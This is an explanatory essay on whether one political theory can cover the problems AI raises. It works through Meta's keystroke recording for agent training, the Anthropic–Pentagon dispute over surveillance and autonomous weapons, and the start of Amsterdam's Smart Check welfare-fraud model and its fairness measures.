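# Whether a single political theory can cover the political problems raised by AI

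## What a single political theory of AI would have to do

A political theory is a systematic account of how people should live together under shared institutions, who may hold power over whom, and what people owe one another. Artificial intelligence (AI) has given political theorists many problems to address. Governments and employers can use AI to watch people closely and cheaply. Companies can use it to do work that people are now paid to do, and the profits may go to a few owners. Some researchers also fear that very capable systems could cause a catastrophe that would harm people who never agreed to the risk.

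A clerk who loses a job to software has a different complaint from a citizen whom the police track by camera. It is an open question whether one theory could address these and the other problems on the list, or whether each needs its own. Much depends on what people expect from a theory and what they mean by "one".

### Three jobs

According to *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024), the central task of political philosophy is to help people work out how to live together. Philosophers analyse social relations, diagnose their failings and set out ideals for changing them. People who apply a political theory to a practical problem therefore need it for three things: working out what is wrong with an arrangement and why, identifying which institutions would fix it (such as a law, a court, a tax or a ban), and ranking aims when they cannot have all of them at once.

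The familiar tasks for a political theory of AI are diagnosing problems and proposing remedies. *The Political Philosophy of Data and AI* (Zimmermann, Vredenburgh and Lazar, 2022) introduced a journal issue whose contributors aimed to do both. They sought to explain clearly what is wrong with present institutions and technologies, analyze what makes a system just and democratically legitimate, and offer arguments that could guide action.

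That list leaves out ranking, which is the best reason to want a single theory. An expert on privacy and an expert on health care could each identify a wrong and propose a remedy independently. But the remedies can conflict, for instance when a strict limit on data collection makes a diagnostic tool less accurate. Separate theories of privacy and health provide no way to weigh one against the other. Lazar gives an example of a ranking. In a grave emergency, unaccountable power may be the only means to an end important enough to justify it. Such emergencies should be rare, and outside them those who hold power must meet the objections to it, even when the results are good.

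### Common cause, common wrong, common remedy

Several problems can count as a single problem in three ways. They have a common cause if they arise from the same source, a common wrong if they are objectionable for the same reason, and a common remedy if the same institutions would fix them. It is easy to mistake proof of one of these for proof of all three.

A recent case at Meta, which owns Facebook, shows how they differ. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the company was installing software on its US employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. Meta wanted to use the recordings to train AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, to do office work. It was also planning to lay off 10% of its staff worldwide. Roytburg's *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes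 to train AI tools* (2026) put the planned cuts at up to 20%, and reported Meta's assurances that it had safeguards for sensitive content and would use the data only to train AI.

It is uncertain whether the agents would take over the work of the people laid off. But a company that succeeds in building such agents will probably need fewer office workers, so the recording and the threat to jobs both come from the effort to automate office work.

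The complaints about surveillance and lost income do not obviously share a wrong, because each could arise without the other. If Meta had guaranteed every job for life, staff would still have worked under a recorder that they were badly placed to refuse, because they depended on the company for their pay. If Meta had instead trained its agents on well-paid volunteers, nobody would have had a complaint about surveillance, but anyone whose work the agents later took over would still have lost an income.

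Meta paused the programme in June after leaving sensitive employee data exposed (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). By September, it had suspended the programme following protests by workers and an internal leak (Business Standard, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*). Stopping the software ended the recording but did nothing for anyone facing dismissal, who would need a different remedy, whether severance pay, retraining or some share in what the agents earn.

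A trade unionist could correctly object that a collective agreement would have dealt with both, by limiting the recording and setting terms for layoffs. A remedy described as loosely as "give workers a say" fits almost any problem, but the agreement itself would need separate clauses on data and pay, each justified by different reasons.

### Basic principles and working principles

The word "one" is also ambiguous, because a theory can have a single basic principle and dozens of working ones. A basic principle supports everything else in the theory. A working principle is a rule that officials, firms and citizens can follow in a particular setting.

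Utilitarianism, the view that the right rules and institutions are those that produce the most well-being overall, shows how this works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* gives the example of the rule "keep your agreements". People follow the rule without calculating the consequences each time, but the utilitarian's reason for having it is that it lets people plan and coordinate. In the same way, a utilitarian could defend both a ban on recording staff without their consent and an income for workers displaced by AI by arguing that each increases total well-being.

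This unity has a drawback, because justice often depends on the past, such as what someone deserves or was promised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a utilitarian has to turn each of these reasons into a prediction about consequences. If an employee protests "you had no right to record me," the utilitarian answers that bans on recording have good effects. Many people would call that the right verdict for the wrong reason, and the verdict would change if the effects did.

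Two people with opposed basic principles may accept the same rule on consent. So "one theory covers AI" could mean that many rules share a single justification, or, more modestly, that certain rules have wide support.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on justice, David Miller is pessimistic that a single theory can cover even justice, which is only one part of political theory. He examines utilitarianism, social contract theories and egalitarianism, and concludes that none of them can accommodate and explain most of the convictions about justice that people hold with confidence. This leaves partial theories for particular domains. Miller is a party to this dispute, as a pluralist. *Two ways to think about justice* (Miller, 2002) defends the view that different principles apply in different contexts, with no master principle above them. A monist, who believes in one basic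 principle, can reply that some of the convictions people hold with confidence are mistaken and should be given up.

### Six theories in brief

Six families of theory do most of the work in debates about AI.

- Utilitarians judge rules and institutions by the total well-being they produce, whoever enjoys it.
- Rawlsian liberals follow the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose for their society if none of them knew their own place in it. They put equal basic liberties first, and then the difference principle: economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible.
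- Libertarians care about coercion and about how people came by what they own, in the summary that *Justice After Identity* (2026) gives. If nobody used force or fraud, they accept the result, however unequal.
- Republicans, in a sense unrelated to the American party, object to domination: being subject to another's power to interfere in one's choices at will, whether or not anyone uses that power.
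- Democratic theorists ask whether the people who live under a power have authorised it, and whether they can hold it to account as equals.
- Marxists begin with who owns the means of production. They hold that owners live off the labour of others, and that ownership shapes law and politics too.

These theories disagree about what, if anything, is wrong in Meta's case, even before the question of a remedy arises. A libertarian might find nothing wrong if the company owns the computers and the staff accepted contracts they are free to leave. A Rawlsian would look beyond the company, because Rawls applied the difference principle to the background system of law, "not to particular transactions or distributions", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. The principle therefore bears on taxes, benefits and property law, and hardly at all on one firm's decision to dismiss people.

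Republicans offer the most to anyone who wants a single theory. In their view, the recording and the layoffs share a wrong, because the same managers can impose either one at will. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this idea beyond the workplace, to algorithms that influence what people think and do while those people have little power over the algorithms, and to technology executives whose influence on elections is outside the control of state institutions.

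Lazar resists this move, arguing that complete freedom from the possibility of interference is neither achievable nor desirable, and that "domination" combines several distinct concerns into one value that explains less than they do separately. Lazar prefers to keep three values: freedom from wrongful interference and the risk of it, relations between people as equals, and a society's collective control over the terms of its own life. The layoffs support this criticism. A firm under strict rules, with an elected works council and a right of appeal, might dismiss a thousand people because machines have become cheaper. They would lose their living even though nobody had acted at will. A republican can answer that people without an income are at the mercy of the next employer, but this explains only some of the harm, because it leaves out people who are simply poorer.

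### Old problems and defeated ideas

All six families developed in response to other problems. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that AI affects them in two ways. First, some of the problems AI raises are old ones at unprecedented scale. Philosophers were already asking whether a rule-bound procedure is just when bureaucrats run it, when we may judge a person by statistics about similar people, and why discrimination is wrong. They can ask the same questions about software.

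In other cases the inherited ideas themselves fail, and Zimmermann and colleagues give three examples. Theories of privacy developed around the eavesdropper and the panopticon, a prison design that lets a guard watch every cell. They fit badly with decentralised surveillance, in which a company can infer intimate secrets from the traces people leave online. Ideas of legitimacy, the property that makes power over people rightful, place authority in a state whose officials answer to voters, but much of the new power belongs to corporations that no electorate authorised. Arguments for free speech presuppose a media environment that no longer exists, and offer no adequate guide to how a society should allocate its collective attention.

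An article in the same journal issue suggests that the line between the two groups is blurry. Creel and Hellman, as Zimmermann and colleagues summarise them, argue that an arbitrary decision does not in itself wrong the individual. Someone turned down by one bank for an arbitrary reason can apply to another. But when many institutions rely on similar software, trained on the same few data sets, the same arbitrary reason can shut a person out everywhere, and that is objectionable. Here scale alone produces the wrong, so a theorist who treats the case as just a larger version of an old problem will miss what has changed.

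A theory can also survive the failure of one of its ideas. Most accounts of legitimacy concern states and their laws, but Lazar applies the democratic idea behind them to private companies. Lazar's example is the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review its decisions about what users may post. The board's rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but Lazar judges that it has no right to govern, because Facebook created it unilaterally and the people subject to its rulings never authorised it.

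*The Political Philosophy of AI* (Coeckelbergh, 2022) presents political philosophy as a toolbox of concepts for issues such as discrimination, democracy and surveillance. According to *Book review* (Vorathumdusdee, 2026), the book also covers environmental and posthumanist views, which extend the discussion to non-human actors. A toolbox is useful for diagnosing problems, but it provides no way to choose when justice supports one policy and democracy another.

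Risse (2023) makes a more ambitious claim in *Brave New World*, that AI forces a reassessment of how the traditions of political thought relate to one another. Liberals, including Risse, have tended to assume that their theories cover technology indirectly, while Marxists have long treated it as central. Risse draws on both, proposing new rights to protect people as knowers and as objects of other people's knowledge, and a presumption of collective control over patterns in data that people generate collectively. In a chapter of *Political Theory of the Digital Age*, Risse also considers how to design AI so that public debate, political power and economic power all serve democracy. This approach comes closer to a single theory than a toolbox does, but it inherits the long-standing dispute between liberals and Marxists over property, because control of data is a question about property.

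The survey chapter *AI and Political Theory* (May 2026) divides the field into justice, democracy and rights. The philosophers Linda Eggert and Rob Reich contributed to it, according to Stanford Law School's *How Will AI Reshape Politics?* (2026). It covers algorithmic injustice, the digital public sphere, human rights in a digital age and the disputed possibility of rights for AI systems, and it discusses which basic commitments theorists may have to rethink. Meta's programme would fall under all three parts, with the recording under rights, the lost pay under justice and the staff's lack of a say under democracy. Catastrophic risk does not clearly fit under any of them. It is hard to treat as a matter of rights, because a right against every risk would forbid ordinary activities such as driving.

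The chapter is part of a volume by a task force of the American Political Science Association (2027), due out in January. *Introduction* (2026) lists "the unprecedented power of a small number of AI corporations" among the themes that recur from chapter to chapter, and this power could be a common cause of the political problems AI raises. The volume's contributors also argue that AI's political effects depend on regulation, institutions and political choices as well as on what the technology can do. If they are right, the same few companies could cause different problems in different countries, and a theorist who correctly identified the cause would still have to work out the wrongs and the remedies.

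### Four questions for every case

Lazar puts three questions to any relation of power: what do people use the power for, how do they use it, and who are they to hold it? AI companies that try to align their models with human values address at best the first, Lazar argues, because they settle the rules by themselves and out of public view. These questions are good for judging a single power. Comparing a welfare office with an AI laboratory also requires knowing who bears the effects and what would help, which suggests a slightly different set:

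1. Who holds the power? At Meta it was the management. If the same kind of actor turns up in case after case, the cases may have a common cause.
2. Whom does it affect, and how? The recording reached US staff through their work computers. Agents that can do office work could reach clerks at other companies, who never had the software on their machines.
3. What exactly is wrong? "Surveillance" and "job losses" are names for topics. An answer has to give the reason for the complaint, precisely enough to show whether the same reason applies elsewhere.
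4. What would remedy it? The answer should name an institution and say what it would do, since "oversight" or "a say for workers" could describe almost anything.

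## The Anthropic and Pentagon dispute over surveillance

Staff at Meta complained about a power that only management held. In the 2026 contract dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, each side accused the other of claiming a power it had no right to. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Officials replied that a private company had no right to limit what an elected government does within the law. Republican political theorists have reason to worry about both powers, so the dispute is a good test of whether their theory offers a remedy as well as a diagnosis.

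### From a contract clause to two courts

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department had its own version from March 2025. By January 2026 the terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always banned the two uses at issue. Despite those bans, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

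In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would leave a large gap. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

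Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, saw the bans as an attempt to gain a veto over military operations. At a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

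Officials also said the surveillance ban was unnecessary. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which was illegal anyway. The government had a better argument that did not depend on anyone's intentions. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that if a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of a product, the military cannot be sure of having it when needed.

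Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. Negotiations had not quite ended. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had just called Anthropic a hostile party in a memorandum, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

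Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August, finding that the government had punished the company for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue in that case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a military system. In a four-page memorandum that was the government's whole rationale, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and cannot see what the military asks it. Lin accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers, but the department had gone much further.

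The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had already refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought one company's financial losses mattered less than the risk of judges managing the military's choice of AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

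The second law, from 2018, is broader. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read it to cover the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work as the buyer needs, whatever the person's motive. Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military cannot use an old version indefinitely. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She took "manipulate" to mean deception because it appears beside "sabotage" in the law, and Anthropic had enforced its terms openly.

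The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They do conflict on free speech. Lin thought the government was retaliating against a critic, while Katsas thought it was rejecting a supplier that would not accept an essential term.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not answered by 20 November. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. *Federal court says US government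 can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) explains that the department can meanwhile keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. The California case continues in another appeals court.

The two courts ruled on how the government may treat a supplier that refuses to help it use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Neither court had to decide whether the government may carry out such surveillance.

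### The cost of watching every camera

Dwarkesh Patel's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026) estimates the cost of having AI watch every security camera in the United States. Patel, a podcaster, is not neutral, having joined a brief on Anthropic's side, but anyone can check the arithmetic. The estimate assumes 100 million cameras and a model that examines one frame from each every ten seconds. Each frame comes to 1,000 tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and price what a model reads, and a million tokens cost 10 cents.

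- A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so each camera supplies about 3.15 million frames.
- At 1,000 tokens a frame, that makes 3.15 billion tokens per camera.
- At 10 cents per million tokens, the model costs about $315 a year per camera, or less than a dollar a day.
- For 100 million cameras, the bill is about $31.5 billion a year.

If each human guard watched twenty screens, monitoring every camera around the clock would take nearly 22 million full-time guards, roughly one American worker in eight. No government could hire that many, and that limit protected people even though nobody had designed it as a safeguard.

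Patel expects the price of a given level of AI ability to fall tenfold each year. The bill would then be about $3 billion after one year, $300 million after two and $3 million after four. That rate may be too optimistic, but the argument does not depend on it. If prices halved each year, the bill would still fall to about $2 billion after four years.

The estimate covers only reading the images. A government would also have to obtain the feeds, many of which belong to shops and households, and then store the results and act on them. For these steps, the law matters more than the price. Patel says that Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with a bank, phone carrier or email provider, and that the government can buy such data in bulk without a warrant. This slightly overstates the lack of protection, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018)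 that police generally need a warrant for a long record of a phone's past locations. But the gap in protection is still large, and it supports Amodei's objection to "all lawful uses".

Officials also interpret the law that is supposed to restrain them. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let investigators collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The National Security Agency, which belongs to the Department of War, took this to cover nearly every phone record in the country, because some might later prove useful. A secret court approved the programme, and the public learned of it only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. A department's promise to act lawfully may therefore restrict it less than citizens suppose.

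### Freedom as non-domination

A government might never use the capacity Patel estimates. Whether citizens would still lose any freedom depends on what freedom is. The philosopher Philip Pettit developed the best-known republican answer. His definition of domination, which *Digital Domination* quotes, requires that the powerful party can interfere at will, without considering what the weaker one wants, and "with impunity," without being penalized for it. The definition applies to each choice separately, so a manager may dominate an employee at work but have no power over the employee's choice of church.

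The rival view, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, is that people are free as long as nobody obstructs them. Pettit tests it with the example of a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. By Berlin's standard, the slave is free as long as the master stays kind. But a prudent slave will study the master's moods and avoid giving offence, so the master controls the slave even without interfering, and Pettit concludes that the slave was never free.

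Interference can also occur without domination. A friend who locks up a drinker's alcohol at the drinker's request interferes with the drinker but doesn't dominate them. Pettit wants laws to work like this. A tax or a speed limit interferes with everyone, but it need not dominate them if they control the government that imposes it.

Defenders of negative liberty, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that they can explain the slave's position without a new idea of freedom. The slave cannot insult the master and walk away unharmed, so the master's power already closes off many combinations of actions. On this account, people lose freedom in proportion to how likely interference is. If a government could use AI to watch everyone but almost certainly never would, Carter and Kramer would say that its citizens had lost very little freedom, while Pettit would say that they had lost a great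 deal, because their safety would depend on the character of whoever was in office.

Pettit therefore has to say when citizens control their government. *On the People's Terms* (Pettit, 2012) gives three conditions. Citizens must share equally in the control, it must not depend on the goodwill of officials or anyone else, and it must be effective enough to pass what Pettit calls the tough-luck test. Under this test, people who lose out from a decision should be able to put it down to bad luck in a fair process, rather than to a hostile will. For example, residents may be unhappy that a new prison is going on their street but still be able to put it down to bad luck, provided the planners listened to objections and could have chosen any street.

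The phone-records programme failed this test. Elected representatives had passed the law, so in a thin sense the people had authorised the programme. But the public could not contest an interpretation of the law that officials kept secret, and had to rely on those officials' restraint. AI could make this worse by replacing the thousands of analysts a state needs to watch its citizens, whose consciences might lead them to refuse an order or leak it, with obedient software. Patel recalls the East German border guards who would not shoot at the crowds in 1989.

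*Digital Domination* also presents Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's republican argument for automation. An algorithm has no will of its own, and it can replace officials who apply the law according to their mood or prejudices. Sparks and Jayaram add that citizens must be able to challenge its decisions, so that it does not merely carry out its makers' will. Secret surveillance cannot meet that condition, because people cannot challenge a system's decision to flag them if they do not know about it.

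### What privacy theorists see

Privacy theorists begin with information rather than power. On one familiar view, people have privacy when they control what others learn about them. American courts drew a harsh conclusion from a similar idea, holding that customers who give their records to a bank take the risk that the bank will pass them on.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of information technology, rejects that conclusion. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that every social setting has norms about how information should flow, and that a practice threatens privacy when it breaks them. She calls this contextual integrity. Describing a flow requires identifying the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the kind of information and the terms on which it passes. A patient tells a doctor about an illness in confidence. If the doctor tells the patient's employer,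 the facts are the same ones the patient shared, but the recipient and the terms have changed. A new practice that breaks a norm may still be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one.

This explains what is wrong with Patel's cameras even though most film places where anyone may look. A shopkeeper records customers to catch thieves and usually looks at the film only after a theft, and customers accept the camera on those terms. But if the government runs the same film through a model and combines it with film from every other shop, it can learn who attends which meetings and who visits which clinic.

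Nissenbaum and Pettit would both condemn a government that did this in secret, but their theories differ in other cases. If officials have built the system but left it switched off, no information has flowed, so contextual integrity gives little reason to object. A republican would still object if officials could switch it on at will. If Congress votes, after a long public debate, to run the system under strict judicial control, the republican's main objection becomes much weaker. Nissenbaum could still ask whether clinics and political meetings can serve their purposes when the state records who attends.

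The privacy theorist is more useful to someone drafting a law, because identifying the wrongful flow of information almost determines the remedy. The law could require a warrant for data the government buys, limit how long it keeps film, or ban combining some sources. "Reduce domination" is much less specific. But privacy covers only half of the dispute. It gives no reason to object to an autonomous weapon, and it doesn't settle whether a company or a government should decide where information may go.

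### The state and the company

Pettit's definition fits the state easily. With cheap AI and weak law, officials could interfere with protesters or journalists at will, and secrecy would give them impunity. Hegseth made a similar charge against Anthropic, accusing it of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions and objecting that its executives were "unelected". A republican like Pettit would say much the same about a company that controlled an army's tools.

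Anthropic's power was modest. Its ban was purely contractual, it could not see what the military did with Claude, and the department had other suppliers. Anthropic could refuse to help with surveillance but could not prevent it. However, Katsas had a point about future versions of Claude, which Anthropic would train as it saw fit. That control could matter far more if the military came to depend on Claude. Patel praises Anthropic's stand but would have turned down the contract as defence secretary. Patel imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the military's satellite internet in any war that Congress had not authorised. No army can let a supplier judge, in the middle of a war, whether such a condition has been met, even if the condition sounds reasonable.

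How a supplier sets its limits also matters. Michael recalled a meeting in December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders said that the department would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the bans. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. A republican should worry more about the power to grant exceptions than about the ban itself. With a fixed ban, everyone knows in advance what the company will not do, but if the company can grant exceptions, a general has to wait for an executive's judgement. Anthropic may have offered exceptions to be flexible, but they increase its discretion.

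The state's power over the company raises a further republican objection. A department can buy from a competitor, as any customer can, but if it threatens a supplier's business with everyone else, it can make other companies afraid to refuse anything. Henderson predicted that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same designation. Katsas would answer that courts still review such decisions, and they did review this one. But the majority let the department exclude Anthropic before hearing its side, and did not require the department to examine Claude's uses one by one to look for a narrower measure.

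A person can consistently condemn both Anthropic's power and the Pentagon's. But someone still has to decide whether the military may use AI to search a billion hours of film, and a theory that explains what is wrong with both doesn't yet identify who would be better placed to decide.

### Who should set the limits

Pettit's test of control rules out leaving the decision to Anthropic's executives, whom citizens cannot remove, or to a Secretary who interprets "lawful" in secret. It supports public rules that people can contest. Congress could define mass surveillance to include bulk data purchases and AI analysis, courts could require warrants, and an independent inspector with access to classified systems could report violations. Suppliers could then refuse unlawful work without setting the legal limits themselves.

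*Digital Domination* follows Pettit in holding that democracy is valuable because it protects people from domination. It criticises the lawyer Jamie Susskind for starting from democracy instead and testing algorithms against whatever moral standards a community adopts democratically. A majority's standards can leave a minority dominated. For example, if voters approved cameras only in immigrant districts, residents who lost every such vote could hardly attribute the result to bad luck.

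This argument shows why a vote is not enough, but not which of several acceptable bodies should decide. Congress, a regulator answerable to Congress and a citizens' assembly might each pass Pettit's test and reach different decisions about the cameras. Someone who disagrees with the result can then ask why that body's decision is binding, which is a question about democratic authority. Niko Kolodny goes further in *The Pecking Order* (2023), arguing that much of what people dislike about domination is being someone's inferior. If so, equal standing is the basic value, and democracy matters because it gives nobody a higher rank than anyone else.

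A republican can reply to Kolodny that surveillance can weaken the control that is supposed to make it legitimate, because opponents of a programme have to organise while under its surveillance. Even the result of a fair and equal vote may therefore be hard to reverse. A democratic theorist who looks only at the vote could miss this, which is a reason to consider non-domination too when judging what a majority may authorise.

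Anthropic's ban protected Americans, but its terms allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence. A theorist of democratic authority may accept this distinction between Americans and foreigners, since a state answers to its own people. It is harder for a republican theorist to justify, because a Canadian whose messages pass through an American server cannot vote in congressional elections and so has even less control over the watchers than an American does. *Digital Domination* recommends supranational institutions for technology companies that operate across borders. Extending that proposal to intelligence agencies would require governments to submit their spies to foreign scrutiny, which few would accept.

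Republican theory therefore needs a theory of democratic authority to choose between institutions and to determine whose control counts. Until an institution with that authority acts, every available default is flawed. In the meantime, there is some case for letting suppliers refuse surveillance uses. A refusal hardly hinders the government while it has other suppliers, and it draws public attention to a gap in the law. But the availability of other suppliers also makes refusal a weak safeguard. Hegseth said other vendors had never raised these concerns, and Patel expects that freely downloadable models will soon be good enough to watch camera feeds, whatever the leading companies refuse to do.

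### Harms that nobody inflicts at will

Anthropic's other ban, on autonomous weapons, shows a limit of the theory. The company's main worry was that Claude would make mistakes. If a weapon mistook a wedding for a military convoy, the guests would die although nobody had chosen to kill them. Pettit's theory would not count this as unjust interference, which requires a more or less intentional attempt to make someone's choices worse. *Digital Domination* gives the example of a passenger who takes a stranger's favourite seat on the train without knowing it.

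That condition also weakens one of the article's examples. A man secretly shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window because targeted advertisements on his other devices might spoil the surprise. The article compares him to a slave flattering a master. But nobody at the advertising company wants to ruin his proposal, and the system would spoil the surprise in much the same way that the passenger took the seat. The article is more convincing about a company that could deliberately hide or promote political content.

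A republican can trace the wrong done by the weapon to the commanders who decided to use it. They chose to expose the wedding guests to a risk of error, and if the guests had no way to hold them to account, that choice was an exercise of arbitrary power. This answer is good but limited, because commanders under perfect democratic control could still deploy an unreliable weapon that killed the guests. Explaining what is wrong in that case requires saying how much risk people may impose on others, which is a different subject from arbitrary power.

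The answer works less well when no one is in command. The price of analyzing a camera frame with AI falls because many companies compete to sell cheaper models, mostly to customers with harmless purposes. No single company could keep the price high by refusing to sell. A republican can object to how officials later use the cheap models, and can demand laws to restrain them, but no one exercised power over anyone else in causing the fall in price that made those laws necessary.

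## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

People with power over others can do harm without meaning to. From 2019 to 2023 the city of Amsterdam worked on Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. Officials wanted to investigate fewer innocent people than their caseworkers did, and they took almost every precaution that experts on responsible AI recommend. They abandoned the model after a pilot. MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported this in June 2025, after the city gave them several versions of the model and its test results.

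The city had reason to be careful after an earlier national scandal. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reprints the magazine's article, the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and, over six years, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The scandal brought down the government in 2021.

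### How the model worked

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and can pass anything suspicious to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the home unannounced. Payments may be late in the meantime. The city finds nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations. Harry Bodaar, who advises the city on welfare policy, admits that in those cases it has "wrongly harassed people".

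Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first reading. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations to learn which details tended to go with a faulty application. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the model turned 15 facts about each applicant into a risk score and flagged anyone above 0.56. The facts included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up separate contributions from the facts, so staff could see what had raised a score.

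Three employees would handle a flagged case before any refusal. One would check the flag, another would investigate and a third would decide, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year, and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection.

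The training data represented ordinary applicants poorly. More than half of the cases in the data were labeled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. The model therefore learned to predict investigators' conclusions about people, which may differ from what those people had done.

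### The recipients' council

In the autumn of 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others. In response to the council's comments, the city used fewer facts about each applicant and dropped age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It also called the algorithm disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

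The 3% figure is less damaging than it looks, because caseworkers already read every application and the model was meant to detect serious errors as well as fraud. Henk Kroon, who helps recipients deal with the city, had a better objection. He feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls", making mistakes harder to correct. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, may be right that the council would never have agreed because its members were too emotional about the benefits system, but that does not address Kroon's objection.

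The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, did not. He doubted that a government is entitled to use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, and he thought no technical improvement could remove that doubt.

### Why fairness measures conflict

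In the city's first test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few governments do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

Whether a model treats two groups equally depends on what one counts. These are Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model:

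| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of people with sound applications wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated foreigners worse than Dutch applicants on the first three measures. The last measure showed the opposite, because a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were mistaken.

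A simpler example shows why this happens. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 are ineligible in A and 100 in B. In each group, a model flags half of the ineligible applicants, and half of the applicants it flags are ineligible.

- In group A it catches 100 ineligible people and wrongly flags 100 others. Since 800 people in the group are eligible, 12.5% of them face a needless investigation.
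- In group B it catches 50 and wrongly flags 50. The group has 900 eligible people, so the figure is 5.6%.

The model is equally accurate about both groups in two respects, yet an eligible person in group A is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. Suppose the designers cut that risk to 5.6% while still catching 100 ineligible people. The model could then wrongly flag only about 44 people in group A, so 100 of its 144 flags in that group, or 69%, would be correct. Flags would then be correct more often for group A than for group B, where half are still wrong. Investigators who knew this would have a reason to treat flagged people differently depending on their group.

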